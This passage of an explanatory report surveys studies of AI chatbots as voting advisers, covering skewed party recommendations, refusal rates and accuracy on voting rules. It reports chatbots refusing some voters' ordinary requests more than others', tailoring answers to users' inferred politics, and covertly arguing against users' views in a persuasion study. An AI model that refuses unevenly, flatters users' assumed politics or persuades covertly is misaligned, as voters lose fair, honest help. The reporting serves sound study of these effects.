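But Gemini's mistakes changed the parties' overall shares of recommendations. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with about 19% for the expert model, a difference of about 600 people. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom the expert model had matched with Die Linke. As in the Netherlands, the chatbot generally chose the correct side of the political spectrum but favoured one party on that side.

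When the researchers repeated the exercise, 85% of respondents got the same party recommendation as before, and each party's total hardly changed. About one voter in seven would therefore have received different advice on another day, but the AfD would still have received roughly 29% of the recommendations.

Atkinson and Saproza offer several explanations. The AfD gets a lot of press coverage, so it may appear more often in the training data. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, or it may weight the issues differently. An adviser that considered only immigration would send the voter in the example above to Party A. If Gemini gave extra weight to immigration, parties that want strict limits on it would gain voters in the same way.

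The study covered only three issues, which leaves out most of politics, including pensions, foreign policy and the candidates themselves. This matters less for the comparison between Gemini and the expert model, because both used the same three issues, than for the comparison with people's actual votes. A voter who chose her party for its pension policy didn't necessarily make a mistake that Gemini could correct. The researchers also uploaded the respondents in tables of 20 and told Gemini to fill in a column, so its answer for one voter may have affected its answer for the next. The study tested only one model, so we don't know whether ChatGPT or Claude would lean towards the same party.

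### When several parties fit equally well

The Japanese study by Miyazaki and Hall shows what models do when a voter's stated view fits several parties. It covered the lower house election of February 8, 2026, specifically the ballot for parties rather than individual candidates. Miyazaki and Hall invented 1,100 voters by combining two genders, urban or rural homes, 11 electoral regions and 25 policy conditions. In one condition the voter gave no opinion, and in the other 24 the voter stated a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of 12 issues and called that issue the most important.

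During the last week of the campaign, they gave these profiles to five models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X. Each model had web search, and a Japanese prompt asked it to choose one of 11 listed parties. Four models answered on all seven days and one on five, giving the study's total of 36,300 profiles.

According to Miyazaki and Hall, voters' stated policy views shifted recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while their gender or where they lived shifted them by 0.5 to 7 points. The chatbots recommended the ruling Liberal Democrats far more often to voters who wanted to amend Japan's pacifist constitution, and the Communist Party far more often to those who wanted to keep it unchanged. The increase for the Communist Party ranged from 37 to 98 points, depending on the model.

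Two other parties on the left, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, opposed the amendment just as firmly, but the version of Grok that searched X recommended the Communists to about 98% of the voters who shared this position. An equal split among the three parties would have given the Communists a third of these recommendations, about 65 percentage points less. The other version of Grok gave these voters almost the same answers, so searching X was not the cause.

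The effect was not equally strong on every issue, as these six examples from the study's results show.

| Voter's view | Change in Communist Party recommendations, lowest to highest of the five models (percentage points) | Other parties with the same position as the Communists |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution as it is | +37.3 to +98.4 | Reiwa, Social Democrats |
| Put welfare before more defence spending | +58.1 to +86.5 | Social Democrats |
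| Move away from nuclear power | +27.5 to +90.5 | Reiwa, Social Democrats |
| Cooperate with China | −0.3 to +60.4 | Liberal Democrats, Reiwa and three others, all neutral |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | −7.3 to +5.8 | Reiwa, Social Democrats and three others |
| Accept more foreign workers | −6.9 to +5.5 | Social Democrats, Centrist Reform Coalition |

On China, two models recommended the Communists to many voters even though the party had told a newspaper that it was neutral on closer relations, while the Social Democrats and Nippon Ishin were clearly in favour. GPT-5 Mini recommended the Liberal Democrats to voters who wanted more foreign workers, raising that party's share by 72 points, although the party was neutral and three others were more favourable. The voter in this profile argued that companies were short of staff, and the model may have associated this argument with the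 Liberal Democrats because they are the party of business.

Voters on the right had a similar problem. When a voter wanted defence spending above 2% of GDP, all five models recommended the Liberal Democrats 22 to 74 points more often. But in the same newspaper's questionnaire, only Nippon Ishin supported going above 2%, while the Liberal Democrats wanted to stay at about that level.

If three parties fit a voter equally well and a chatbot must name just one, any of them is a reasonable answer, including the Communist Party. A voting advice application would give all three the same score and let her choose. On the constitution, both versions of Grok chose the Communists nearly every time. GPT-5 Mini did so for about 73% of these voters, GPT-4o Mini for about 55%, and Gemini for 39%, which is close to an equal share. Although a strong preference for one of the three parties hardly matters to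 the voter, it greatly affects the parties that lose most of the ties.

### Did an open website cause it?

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the pages that models can read. Japan's major newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers, largely because of copyright. The Communist Party's website is fully open, and so is its newspaper, *Akahata*, which publishes news articles and signed editorials. A model that searches the web for party positions may therefore find a lot of material from the Communists and little independent reporting.

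The chatbots' citations support part of this account. Party websites were the main kind of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and most of the links to party websites went to the Communist Party's site. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok also had that site among the five they cited most.

The researchers then tested whether models could recognise party publicity. They asked four models to label each of 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The list contained 13 newspapers and broadcasters, 11 party news pages and six decoys, such as the websites of a university and a pop group. Each model labelled the list 100 times with web search and 100 times without it, with the addresses in a different order each time. The models almost always recognised the newspapers and broadcasters, but sometimes labelled party pages as news, and web search did not reliably help. Miyazaki and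 Hall concede that *Akahata* is a hard case, since it looks like a newspaper and is presented as one. A person who had never heard of it might also label it as news.

Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* presents the open website as the reason for the Communist Party's advantage, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, so the newspapers' barriers evidently did not keep Grok out. Yet Grok recommended the Communists to opponents of constitutional change more often than any other model did. Gemini's sources are almost impossible to trace because it rarely gives links. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a later study of how web pages can gain visibility in AI answers about elections, excluded Gemini because only 10 of its 7,700 answers contained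 usable links.

The best test of the open-website explanation came in March, after the election, when Miyazaki and Hall retested four models with web search switched off. All four still favoured the Communist Party when the voter had left-leaning views, so finding the party's open website through search is probably not the whole explanation. The effect was about as strong as before, or slightly stronger, in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Web search may therefore explain much of the pattern in some models and little of it in others. The party's open pages could also have influenced the models through their training data, which switching off search would not change, but the experiment cannot show whether that happened.

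The first five models were mostly cheaper products, but more capable models also recommended the Communist Party more often in response to left-leaning views. On March 17, Miyazaki and Hall tested the then-flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With web search, left-leaning views raised the party's share of recommendations by 39 to 60 points across the 12 issues. Without it, the increase was 60 points for GPT-5.4, 42 for Claude and 40 for Grok, while Gemini refused to answer 96 of 100 requests.

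This follow-up used less data than the main study. Each model received 100 profiles with web search and 100 without it. Only four profiles in each set gave no policy view, so the baseline for every comparison is four answers. The models could also look up the election result when web search was on. Even so, the increases were about as large as those among the cheaper models before the election, so the problem was not confined to weak models.

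### When refusing favours one side

An assistant that refuses to advise any voter can't favour a party, but most models refuse some voters and advise others. In the American test, refusal rates ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models often had higher refusal rates. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 25% for version 2.0 to 67% for 2.5 and 92% for 3.

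Voters who had nearly made up their minds got the most help. The openly liberal voter got a refusal 6% of the time, and the openly conservative voter 11%. The refusal rate rose to 56% for voters who typically agreed with the Democrats and 64% for those who typically agreed with the Republicans. Voters who disliked their party's methods got a refusal more than 80% of the time, as the researcher had expected, because it is not obvious how they should vote.

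A model can favour one side through its refusals even if every recommendation it makes matches the voter's leaning. The test included equal numbers of voters leaning each way, but Mistral Large 3 recommended the Democrats 37 times and the Republicans 20 times. Qwen 3, a small Chinese model, recommended the Democrats 38 times and the Republicans 47 times. Gemini 3 Flash gave only ten recommendations in 120 answers, all for the Democrats. These differences largely cancelled out across all 12 models, which together recommended the Democrats 361 times and the Republicans 339 times, but someone who uses only one assistant still gets that assistant's pattern.

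Refusals were uneven in Japan as well. GPT-5 Mini refused 16% of requests from voters with left-leaning views and 21% from voters with right-leaning ones. It refused 38% of requests from voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. A company might want its model to be careful about immigration, but people with one view then get less help than people with the other.

Whether a chatbot refuses also depends heavily on how a person asks. Gemini 3 Flash turned down 110 of 120 requests in the American test, yet it filled in a party for thousands of Germans when the request came as a table. In Japan, without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every voter who gave no policy view and advised every voter who gave one. Similarly, the assistants used by the American voters described earlier stopped refusing once the voters supplied a value or a criterion. A model's refusal rate in one study is therefore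 a poor guide to how often it would refuse real users.

### How far invented voters resemble real ones

These studies describe their voters in very different ways. The Japanese voters had one opinion each and the German ones had three, while the Dutch profiles drew on questionnaires of about 30 statements. In each case, the models recommended one party to many voters with similar views and neglected other parties that suited them as well or better. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one artificial way of asking. However, the favoured parties had little in common. They included a far-right party in Germany, the Communists in Japan and the centrist Moderates in Denmark, so nobody could have predicted them from a rule that models lean left or favour large parties.

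Real conversations differ from these tests in ways that could make the advice more or less concentrated. The experiments may overstate how often similar people get the same advice, for two reasons. First, real people can say more about themselves. A Japanese voter who opposes constitutional change might add that she dislikes the Communist Party, or that she cares about a second issue on which the three parties differ, and either remark could lead the assistant to name another party. Second, most of the tests demanded a single name, whereas an assistant in ordinary use may describe several parties and leave the choice to the voter.

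Other differences work in the opposite direction. The Japanese prompt listed all 11 parties, including the small ones. A voter who asks whom to support provides no list, so the assistant may choose only among the parties that come up most often. The Dutch profiles closely matched a party's positions, so a model was more likely to find the right party than it would be for a real person with vague or contradictory opinions. Atkinson and Saproza point out that people are unlikely to put numbers on their preferences, and that earlier conversations could also affect the advice.

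The researchers tested many of the models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps voters use. Miyazaki and Hall sent all their requests this way, one at a time, and list the lack of longer conversations as a limitation. A direct test would start with real conversations about voting advice that people had agreed to share. Researchers could reduce each conversation to a short profile, give the profile to the same assistant and count how often it recommended the same party as before. They could also ask each person to fill in a voting advice application, which would show whether the longer conversation had led to a better match.

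The experiments also tested parties far more than individual candidates. A party has a published programme and years of press coverage, and researchers can look up its position on each issue. Many of the American voters described earlier wanted help with a primary or a school board election, where both the assistant and the researcher have little information about the candidates. Models have difficulty telling the Social Democrats from the Communists in Japan, which suggests that they would also struggle to tell apart two Democrats in a mayoral primary. The error could favour either candidate, and it would be hard to detect without a reliable record of both candidates' positions.

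## Answers on ballot measures, policy and voting rules

Voters also ask assistants about ballot measures, policy and voting rules. When assistants give everyone the same advice on a measure or policy, they can overlook differences in voters' values. Identical answers are desirable for questions about voting rules, provided they are correct.

### Ballot measures

Officials publish the full text of a ballot measure, often with a summary and arguments from both sides, so an assistant has more information to use than it does for a school board race. But most evidence on how assistants handle measures is anecdotal. In November 2025, some X users posted the recommendations Grok had given them for ballots in California and Virginia. These posts can't show how often Grok gave the same advice, because people choose which answers to post and a screenshot can leave out what the user told Grok beforehand.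 A year later, California had 14 propositions on its ballot, and the reporter David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on his own ballot for Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). One voter's ballot can't show what chatbots would tell other voters. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment on three California measures in 2024, but they compared their chatbot, BallotBot, with the official voter guide and not with other assistants.

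No systematic test of several assistants on American ballot measures seems to exist. The nearest substitute is Barmettler's study of 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave each model the short summary of each proposal from the official booklet sent to Swiss voters and told it to answer only yes or no. He did not describe a voter, so the answers show how a model responds when it isn't told a voter's values. The study's totals imply that voters approved 22 of the 48 proposals, or 46%, which can serve as a benchmark for the models' answers in German.

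| Model | Yes answers | Tilt towards yes (percentage points) | Answers that matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | +19 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | +8 | 70% |
| Command A | 50% | +4 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | +4 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | +2 | 98% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | −1 | 85% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | −29 | 71% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | −40 | 60% |

The models did not lean the same way. Llama favoured 31 of the proposals and Grok only three, so their users would have received opposite advice on at least 28. Grok answered no to 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote, and to 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change. It could also be a tendency to answer no whatever the question. Both explanations fit the results because a yes vote in a Swiss referendum normally approves something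 new. Rewriting each question so that yes keeps the present law would show which is right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude gave nearly identical answers on the 48 proposals. Both answered yes to all 22 that passed, and they differed on at most three of the others, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.87. GPT-5.4 and Grok agreed on only 28 to 30 proposals, when chance alone would produce about 25. A voter who checked GPT-5.4's answers against another chatbot's would almost always have found agreement with Claude, but a conflict with Grok on about two proposals in five.

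However, these two models may match the actual results so closely because their training data included news reports of how the votes turned out, in which case they may have repeated known results instead of judging the proposals. Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched the result in 80% of earlier votes and 75% of later ones, and Llama in 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes. GPT-5.4 was too new for this check to be very informative.

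The answers also depended on the prompt's language and how much information it included, neither of which reflects a voter's values. Llama answered yes to 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. When Barmettler supplied the whole booklet, with arguments for and against, Grok's yes rate rose from 6% to 25%, although it answered only 36 of those questions. Gemini refused almost every question when given only the short German summary, but just 13% when given the full text. A voter who pastes in the official booklet may therefore get advice that someone who asks a short question does not.

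In a good American test, researchers would ask several assistants about many ballot measures before the election, so that the results could not influence the answers. They would ask each question repeatedly, both without any information about the voter and on behalf of voters with different values. Comparing the answers would show whether, for example, a lean towards yes on a school bond disappears once a voter mentions that her tax bill is already too high.

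The number of measures tested matters more than the number of times each question is repeated. If two assistants agree on about 80% of California's 14 propositions, the margin of error for their agreement on ballot measures in general is about 21 percentage points either way. Asking each question a hundred times would hardly reduce that margin, but using 150 measures from many states would cut it to about six points. Researchers should also include measures on which a yes vote keeps an existing law, and report refusals separately.

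### Policy questions

Researchers have tested models on policy questions much more often than on ballot measures, but the results may not carry over to ballot measures. On the Swiss voting advice questionnaire, the eight models Barmettler tested generally agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it agreed with on the referendums, although with so few models Barmettler could easily have missed a modest link.

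Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who also co-wrote the Japanese study, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which looked neutral on average. Elon Musk's xAI models had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left, although the company advertises them as unbiased.

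Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. One Alibaba model had argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. People found the neutral answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them.

If every company gave its models this instruction, their answers would probably become more alike but lean less to one side. This would help a voter who wants to understand the death penalty more than one who has to vote on it tomorrow. Hall warns that neutrality can reinforce the status quo. This is a particular concern for ballot measures because a voter who remains unsure may vote no. He also points out that how neutral an answer looks doesn't show whether it is accurate.

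A Washington Post test of six newer models in 2026 found large differences. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab presents as a conservative chatbot, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

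But the newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a replication that got similar results with the same instructions. Without the word limit, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the newspaper's instructions it fell to 34%. Leaving out fringe questions as well, such as whether the US should conquer new territory for resources, reduced it to 16%. With the same changes, Claude's share fell from 38% to 17%, then 9%, then zero.

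An answer can mention both sides and still favour one of them. On the mainstream questions, without the newspaper's instructions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Other AI models did most of this scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The models tested in these American studies mostly lean in the same direction, but by very different amounts, so how slanted an answer a voter gets depends partly on which assistant they use.

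### Answers that change with the user

These tests did not tell the model who was asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of questions. That share fell to 14 to 43%, depending on the model, when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

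If half of the voters introduced themselves in the first way and half in the second, the answers would on average be closer to the Democrats' on 50 to 68% of questions. The overall lean would be smaller than when nobody mentioned their politics, but the two halves of the electorate would get very different answers. Different assistants could still give the same voter similar answers, since all six models' answers shifted in the same direction.

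On the researchers' main measure, the Republican introduction moved the answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one. Answers that already lean left have little room to move further left. The models may also treat a user who reveals nothing as left-leaning. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

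A good adviser should adapt to a voter's values, but a party label is a poor guide to them. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between users who state an opinion and users who reveal only an identity, whose opinions the model must infer from a stereotype. If a Republican teacher tells a chatbot only her party, it might argue against a school bond she wants to pass, and it might do the same for every other Republican who asks. Advice would then become more uniform within each party, even as it differed more between parties.

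Users don't have to mention their politics for this to happen. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics in three countries and found that the models' stances also shifted with the terms a user chose and the assumptions built into the question. Someone who asks about a "death tax" may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks about an "estate tax". *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could influence its answers on seemingly unrelated topics, although memory had a small effect in the Princeton audit.

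Older models behaved similarly. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day during the presidential campaign, and began some of them with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". All the models in this part of their analysis reacted to such phrases to some degree. When asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Democrats and Republicans much of the same information, but its answer to Democrats began with their party's wish to expand access, while its answer to Republicans began with Republican priorities such as lower costs and consumer choice. Each user sees only one version, so neither would notice the difference in emphasis. Cen and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, which doesn't show how far the models' positions moved.

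Answers like these could reinforce what people already believe, but none of these experiments measured users' beliefs afterwards. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites earlier research in which people tended to strengthen their existing views even when the chatbot was not personalised. Cen suggested to Fortune (2025) that an assistant might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and tailor later ones to the conversation. Voters would then start with the same facts but could still get different recommendations.

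### Voting rules and facts

In June 2026, ISD asked six models 150 questions about voting in ten states, in English and in Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers were correct and complete, 16% were unclear or left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% correct and complete, followed by Gemini with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, 55% of all answers were correct and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

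Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3, an error that checking almost any other assistant would have exposed. But five of the six models gave the same wrong deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mail-ballot signature that officials couldn't verify. They put it at five business days after the election (Tuesday, November 10). The 2026 rule was five calendar days (Sunday, November 8). A voter who asked a second assistant would probably have received the same wrong answer.

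Every model gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania in at least one language. These answers warned that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the outer envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not.

ISD's figures suggest that such shared mistakes are more than coincidence. Each question received 12 answers, one from each model in each language, and about 15% of all answers were outdated or wrong. ISD found four questions with at least seven bad answers. If errors were unrelated, such a question would turn up only about once in ten studies of this size. A model that makes a mistake in English may well repeat it in Spanish, which explains some of the difference. But even if every model made exactly the same mistakes in both languages, there would be only about one such question in a study of this size.

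Comparing assistants helps more in some states than in others. In Arizona, the models' accuracy differed fairly little and none scored above 70%, which ISD attributes to a lack of easy-to-find current information. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so a second assistant could often have corrected the first. Using official sources did not guarantee a better answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Answers without citations were much worse, and only a third were complete.

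The models also handled well-known false claims better than obscure ones. They refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims ISD put to them in English, but five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. ISD thinks heavy news coverage and fact-checking make well-known claims easier to refute.

ISD chose states with recent rule changes or a history of controversy, so its error rates are probably higher than the national average. It also asked each question only once, so the differences between models are approximate.

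AI tools did better on simpler questions. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American nonprofit States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on questions such as how to register and when the primary is. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 answers did. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the second round covered fewer states and different questions, and many of Google's answers were only lists of links with no statements to check. Questions about election news are harder. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

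An answer can leave out candidates even when everything it says is correct. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, and Google's summaries did so 44.4% of the time. Arizona accounted for much of this, since it had at least nine declared candidates and others could still enter the race. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that an answer may name the Republican and the Democrat but no third-party candidates. If several assistants omit the same minor candidates, a voter who compares their answers may never learn they are running.

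A company can also change the answers for many voters at once. In early February 2026, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 56% of its answers mentioned the state's official election website. None of the lists did, although some linked to government pages.

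## Whether voters follow the advice

A lean in an assistant's answers affects an election only if voters act on those answers. Suppose a voter asks an assistant about a school bond. She might learn that it would add $200 a year to her property tax. The assistant's arguments might make her more certain if she already planned to vote yes, or change her mind if she planned to vote no. Or she might have no view, ask which way to vote and follow the recommendation without weighing the arguments.

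An assistant can move votes towards the option it favours by persuading a voter or by choosing for her. Learning a fact usually doesn't change her vote, but she may switch if the $200 figure surprises her. If an assistant gives thousands of voters the same wrong figure, many of them may switch together. Becoming more confident in her choice doesn't change it, but could affect whether she votes.

The follow rate is the share of all voters who adopt an adviser's recommendation in place of their own judgment. This clearly includes voters who let the adviser choose for them. Voters who are persuaded are a less obvious case because they have considered some arguments, but if the adviser selected those arguments, their votes depend on the adviser in much the same way.

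### What voters learn

Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer questions about California ballot measures from the state's official voter guide. In October 2024, they enrolled 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three propositions: raising the minimum wage to $18 an hour, letting local governments expand rent control, or toughening penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants got BallotBot and half got the guide as a web page. Everyone then took a five-question quiz with their source open in the same window, earning 20 cents for each correct answer.

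On in-depth questions, whose answers were further into the guide, people using the guide got 75.7% right. BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher, which cut the error rate by more than half. They also answered about seven seconds faster per question and were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which people could answer from the guide's first page or two.

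Much of this gain probably came from users looking up answers rather than learning them. Users pasted in a quiz question in about 35% of their exchanges with BallotBot. A week later, Ash and colleagues gave the participants who returned another quiz, without access to either source. The BallotBot group scored 0.3 points lower than the guide group, with a margin of error of about three points, so any lasting advantage was far smaller than 13.7 points. This matters less for voters who fill in their ballots with the chatbot open, because they don't need to remember the answers.

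After election day, participants reported how they had voted. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Measure | Voters reporting a choice | Yes vote in the guide group | Difference with BallotBot (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 32, minimum wage | 262 | 65.6% | +1.0 | −10 to +12 |
| Proposition 33, rent control | 218 | 53.3% | +8.6 | −5 to +22 |
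| Proposition 36, criminal penalties | 240 | 52.7% | +9.0 | −3 to +21 |

All three intervals include zero, so the experiment found no clear effect on the direction of votes, but they also include very large effects. Proposition 32 lost by 51% to 49%, so a shift of less than two points across the electorate would have passed it. The experiment was too imprecise to distinguish such a shift from no effect. A null result is good evidence that an effect is small only when the interval is narrow, as it was for the second quiz.

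Combining the three measures gives an increase of just under six points in the yes vote, with an interval from −1 to +13. This may be weak evidence of a push towards yes, but there is no particular reason why a chatbot should affect votes on a wage rise and tougher sentencing in the same way. Researchers would need about 20,000 voters, split between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift on one closely divided measure. Ash and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to measure knowledge and the effort of acquiring it, but also collected data on voting.

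Even a much larger version of the BallotBot study could not have measured how often voters follow a chatbot's advice, because BallotBot was designed to answer questions from the official guide, which prints arguments for and against each measure, and not to recommend a vote. The comparison group had the same guide, so the study shows what a chatbot adds to official information, not its effect on someone who would otherwise have read nothing. An average effect can also miss voters who follow advice in opposite directions. If an assistant told half its users to vote yes and the other half to vote no, the total yes vote might not change even if they all obeyed.

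BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout, with a difference of −0.7 points and a margin of error of about 4.5. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested a different guide, also described by Stanford Impact Labs, that drew on data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. In that experiment, which had 2,474 participants in California and Texas, the guide's users reported higher intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. But people don't always vote when they intend to, so the BallotBot figures, collected after the election, are better evidence on turnout, although they are also self-reported.

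There is little sign that chatbots make people more confident in the views they already hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which participants discussed issues including housing, immigration and economic policy with an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken their stated views. Political conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence of strengthening. An assistant that agrees with a voter may therefore harden her opinion less than one might fear.

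### Chatbots told to persuade

There is much better evidence that chatbots can change minds when researchers instruct them to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They randomly assigned people to chat with a bot that promoted one side, and measured how the participants' opinions and voting intentions changed (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

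More than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A shift of a few points need not change a vote, but one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking with the pro-Harris bot, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, which quotes other press coverage. For the pro-Trump bot, the figure was one in 35. Some people change their answer when asked again even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so these figures may overstate the bots' effect.

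The effects were larger elsewhere, averaging ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The largest effect was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, where the bots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points. Voters had probably spent far less time thinking about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, on whom they had had years to form a view. If that explains the difference, assistants may have more influence over ballot measures than over presidential races. But only about 500 people took part in the ballot-measure experiment, according to Scientific American, so its estimate is the least certain.

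Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. In the main experiments, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved their ratings about 14 points further and the debaters about eight. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

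AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made more of them. A voter who asks an assistant to explain a ballot measure also gets a fast, dense answer, and would probably also struggle to spot a mistake in it.

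Persuasiveness also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If models differed in the same way when giving ordinary advice, two assistants with equal and opposite leans would not cancel out, even with equal numbers of users.

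When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for a campaign that starts months before the election, but not for a voter who asks an assistant while filling out her ballot.

In all these studies, people had a conversation meant to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no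 question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that a hidden lean would much affect people who mostly use an assistant for recipes and homework. It is less reassuring about voting advice, because a voter who asks how to vote has brought up the subject herself, while the one-point average includes anyone in the covert group who hardly ever mentioned the policy.

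*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nobody has found evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also warns that it may be difficult to turn an ability to persuade into real influence. Campaigns have to get voters' attention before they can persuade them. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters would rather not spend that long discussing policy with a campaign's bot. But someone who asks ChatGPT about a judge has already given it her attention. Her conversation is also private, so researchers looking for large AI campaigns would not see it.

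### Why asking for help is different

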